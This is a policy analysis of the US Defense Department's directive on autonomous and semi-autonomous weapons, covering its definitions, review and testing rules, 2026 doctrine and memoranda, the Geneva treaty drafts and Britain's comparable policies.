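The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on intention. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, and they count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker detects only the chosen targets when it switches on. The same missile, fired carelessly into a crowded area, could attack something nobody chose. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and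 a definition that depends on intention makes agreement harder. The directive limits this loophole. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval unless they have it.

The 2012 directive referred to "human operators" in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, and the 2023 version of that passage drops the word "human". Software still cannot fill the role, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

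### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers of both kinds of weapon to leave the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every attack, because then no autonomous weapon could comply. A commander might exercise the judgment beforehand by choosing the area, time and kind of target, much as Wood argues people can control a weapon they cannot recall.

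Because the rule concerns what the design allows, a weapon could satisfy it and still be used by staff who approve targets in seconds. Other duties reduce this risk. Each service must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and must make sure that they and their commanders understand the system's limits. The display must show the system's status, which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and how to turn functions on and off. A display like this might have saved the pilot of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, when, by Hawley's account, the director's order to prepare the launchers made a battery in automatic mode fire.

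A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator before continuing.

Much of the directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The strike on the school in Minab does not fit this definition well, because United Nations investigators concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. If staff believed the building was part of the base, the missiles did what their users intended. The definition also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders, but the directive mainly guards against weapons doing something their users did not intend. It gives much less protection when people choose a target based on an outdated record.

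### Two reviews by senior officials

The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition review it again before it enters service.

In the first review, the officials verify that the design allows human judgment, keeps attacks within set limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the developers have a test plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second review, the officials verify that the developers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also check that a full legal review is complete and that someone will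 monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

The directive requires new approvals for a modified weapon if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. It doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count as substantial. When engineers retrain the software often, many small updates could together produce a very different weapon, even if none of them seems substantial by itself.

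Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- weapons that defend deployed remote-controlled or autonomous vehicles, on the same two conditions;
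- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as equipment that disables electronics.

The second exemption is sensible for missile defence because an operator may have only seconds and an incoming missile has nobody inside. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to attack. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify today, even though the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 happened because soldiers mistook crewed aircraft for missiles. The exemption is easiest to defend where few friendly or civilian aircraft are flying.

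In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the 2012 text also allowed officials to waive testing. The 2023 waiver seems narrower. It covers the senior approvals and what officials verify in them, while the duties to test the weapon and review its legality are in other parts of the directive that the waiver does not mention.

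Outsiders can't tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had, saying he could not comment on individual weapons. The armed forces may have built no weapon that needed review, reviewed some in secret, or interpreted the exemptions broadly. The directive calls for programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, but it does not require anyone to publish the explanation.

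### How much testing is enough

Exempt weapons still need testing. The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Changes made after the first operational tests need tests to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. Each new operating state may also need its own tests.

These duties are broad but include no numbers. The trials must provide "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, one programme might accept 50 images of civilian trucks in snow without a false alarm, another might require 3,000, and both could claim to have followed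 the directive.

### The directive applied to four systems

| System | Category | Senior review | Duties on testing and human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that advises analysts | Probably outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon | No | Only if it is part of a weapon |
| Drone that locks on to an object its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes |
| Unarmed driverless truck | Outside the directive | No | No |
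| Armed driverless vehicle whose operator selects each target | Semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes |
| Armed driverless vehicle whose software can select targets | Autonomous weapon | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Yes |

The classifier is the hardest case because the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, yet software that points out and ranks targets can belong to a semi-autonomous weapon. The same neural network could therefore fall under the directive in a tank's gunsight but outside it in an office where analysts prepare target lists. This difference is hard to justify, since the network may influence hundreds of strikes a day in the office and only a few in the gunsight.

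CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right when it selects targets and decides what to strike. The argument is strong for software that sends its choice directly to a weapon, but weaker for an advisory tool, because a person still selects the target, at least formally. Even so, treating an advisory tool as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would require realistic testing and user training, without adding a senior review. A realistic test of Maven would then have to include outdated records as well as blurred images.

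The directive lists terminal guidance, which the lock-on drone uses, as a semi-autonomous function as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the target. The drone stays in this category even if its link fails after the pilot has locked on, because the definition does not require the link to last until impact. The directive excludes manually guided munitions, so it probably does not cover an attack drone that a pilot flies by hand all the way to the target, but adding lock-on would bring that drone under the directive. The directive binds only US forces, so it does not apply to Ukraine's drones.

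The drone's category becomes doubtful if its software loses a tank in smoke and locks onto another vehicle, because the drone would then attack something no operator had selected. The directive's rule that a weapon must stop or ask for input covers this case in principle, but the software can follow the rule only if it detects the switch. Testers should therefore have vehicles cross in front of each other and disappear behind buildings, and count how often the drone changes target without breaking off the attack.

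The truck is the simplest case because the directive expressly excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person or software drives them. If a unit mounts a machine gun on the truck, the rules on weapons apply.

An armed vehicle's category depends on how its gun is controlled and hardly at all on how it drives. A vehicle that drives itself for 15 kilometres is semi-autonomous if a gunner selects every target, while a vehicle that a soldier steers remotely is autonomous if its turret can select targets and fire by itself. Driving still matters for the rule on time and area, because a scout vehicle that strays into a village takes its weapon with it. The exemption for defending driverless vehicles would also let a turret shoot down drones automatically, under an operator's supervision, without senior review. The exemption would not apply if the turret's software could also select people as targets.

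### New doctrine and a missing update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets but didn't announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The document isn't classified, but the latest public edition is from 2018.

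The new chapter changes what staffs may expect to do, but it does not contradict the directive, which has never required a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which can be true now even if the doctrine describes a different future. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

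A new edition of the directive could have done so. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to a debate about whether the government adequately limits the use of AI in bombing. No updated text appears to have become public by December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version, as it did with the doctrine.

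NSPM-11 gives some hints. It calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An operator who stops a weapon after its first wrong strike has taken corrective action, so the definition describes a power to intervene rather than judgment. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", but it doesn't order the Pentagon to remove that phrase from the directive.

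Another provision requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without official knowledge and approval. This removes a check that a supplier could otherwise use against a customer it distrusts. It also has a safety benefit, because an unannounced update could invalidate earlier test results. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, but they need to publish them only "where appropriate".

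### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team setting up the command, Project Agincourt, aims to have a first working version by 1 October 2027 and planned to propose a commander to the president by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to rapidly build and sustain affordable unmanned systems.

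Vincent writes that the new command needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law, though the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command and give it authority over operational testing.

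That last power calls for caution, because a command whose purpose is to field unmanned systems quickly would have a reason to accept shorter tests. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who does not run the weapons programmes, oversees the standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. The command could still run useful trials, since it would know how units use the weapons, but an independent tester should be able to reject the results.

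### The draft rules in Geneva

The United Nations discussion takes place mainly in a group of government experts in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its chair circulated several versions of a working draft, known as the "rolling text". The 2024 and 2025 versions show the draft's approach, though later ones may differ in wording.

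Those drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. This description is close to the American definition and would cover an armed vehicle that selects and attacks targets by itself. It would probably not cover a drone that locks on to an object its pilot chose, the analysts' classifier or the unarmed truck.

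The drafts also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, judgment, with control, the term that supporters of a treaty prefer. To achieve this, the drafts listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. These limits are more concrete than the directive's "appropriate levels", because an inspector can check, for example, whether a weapon stops after 30 minutes. But the drafts left states to decide how long is acceptable. They also covered legal reviews, testing and user training.

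Governments have disagreed about whether such rules should bind them. The United States has long resisted a new treaty, preferring voluntary commitments and national policies like its own directive. Russia has argued that the existing law of war is enough. More than 100 states, including Austria, have supported a binding agreement, and many of them favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. NDTV reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "morally repugnant".

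The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and use only where civilians are not present. A ban on targeting people would go much further than the directive, which requires senior review of such weapons but does not prohibit them. It would also remove the need for software to recognise a surrender. However, it would prevent a force from using an autonomous weapon against infantry even in an empty desert, where the risk to civilians is small.

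The consensus rule lets any state block a treaty. States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel mines, but the countries building the most advanced weapons might then refuse to join.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Advisory classifiers and unarmed vehicles are largely outside both sets of rules, so other controls have to cover them, such as the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that agreement, but the 2023 directive requires its forces to review the legality of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons when they buy or modify them, with particular attention to the law of war.

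A legal review can cover an advisory classifier if the lawyers treat it as part of a weapon or as a new method of warfare, but they may not. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment. Under the memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the required information, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. But if a gun crew uses a sensor to identify what is approaching, the sensor's errors can lead them to shoot at a friendly aircraft.

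Speed is well justified here, because soldiers die waiting for equipment that could stop attacking drones. Ten days is enough for lawyers to read existing test results, but hardly enough to order new trials if those results omit civilian aircraft. The memo also requires approvers to use earlier test results from other services or agencies. This avoids duplicate work, but a good result in open desert is weak evidence of how the equipment would perform beside an airport.

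### Guidelines for software that isn't a weapon

The Pentagon also has general guidelines for AI. A 2021 memo lists six tenets of responsible AI, including testing and monitoring in real time. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically.

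According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project in use. Some projects were at an early stage, so these gaps may close, and ten projects cannot represent 300. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a departmental instruction. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

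The tenets are weak protection for a tool like Maven because they are only advice, whereas an official who ignores the 2023 directive breaks the department's policy.

### Safety rules for unarmed vehicles

A driverless truck is subject to ordinary safety engineering. The Pentagon's general standard for this is Military Standard 882E, which the directive also requires for weapons. Under the standard, engineers rate how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hazard. Software that could kill someone and acts without leaving anyone the chance to intervene needs the most rigorous checks. This includes software that steers and brakes at road speed.

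The standard suits driving better than the directive would, since driving a truck requires avoiding accidents but not judging who is a lawful target. It specifies how thorough engineers should be, but not how many miles to test or what speed is safe in dust. The officers who approve the truck still have to set those limits for the place where it will drive.

### Britain's broader policy

Britain's policy covers more of the gap. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient and has not backed a new treaty. It has joined the agreement that contains Article 36, so legal review of new weapons is a treaty obligation and not only national policy.

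The ministry followed this in 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies throughout defence. It covers an analyst's classifier and a driverless supply truck as well as weapons, and requires named people to take responsibility for a system's risks. This is a better starting point than a rule that applies only once a system is armed. However, it is an internal policy that the ministry can change, and its breadth makes its guidance less precise. A project team has to work out for itself, for example, that a target classifier needs thousands of pictures of civilian trucks and that a supply truck needs a reliable way to stop for a child.
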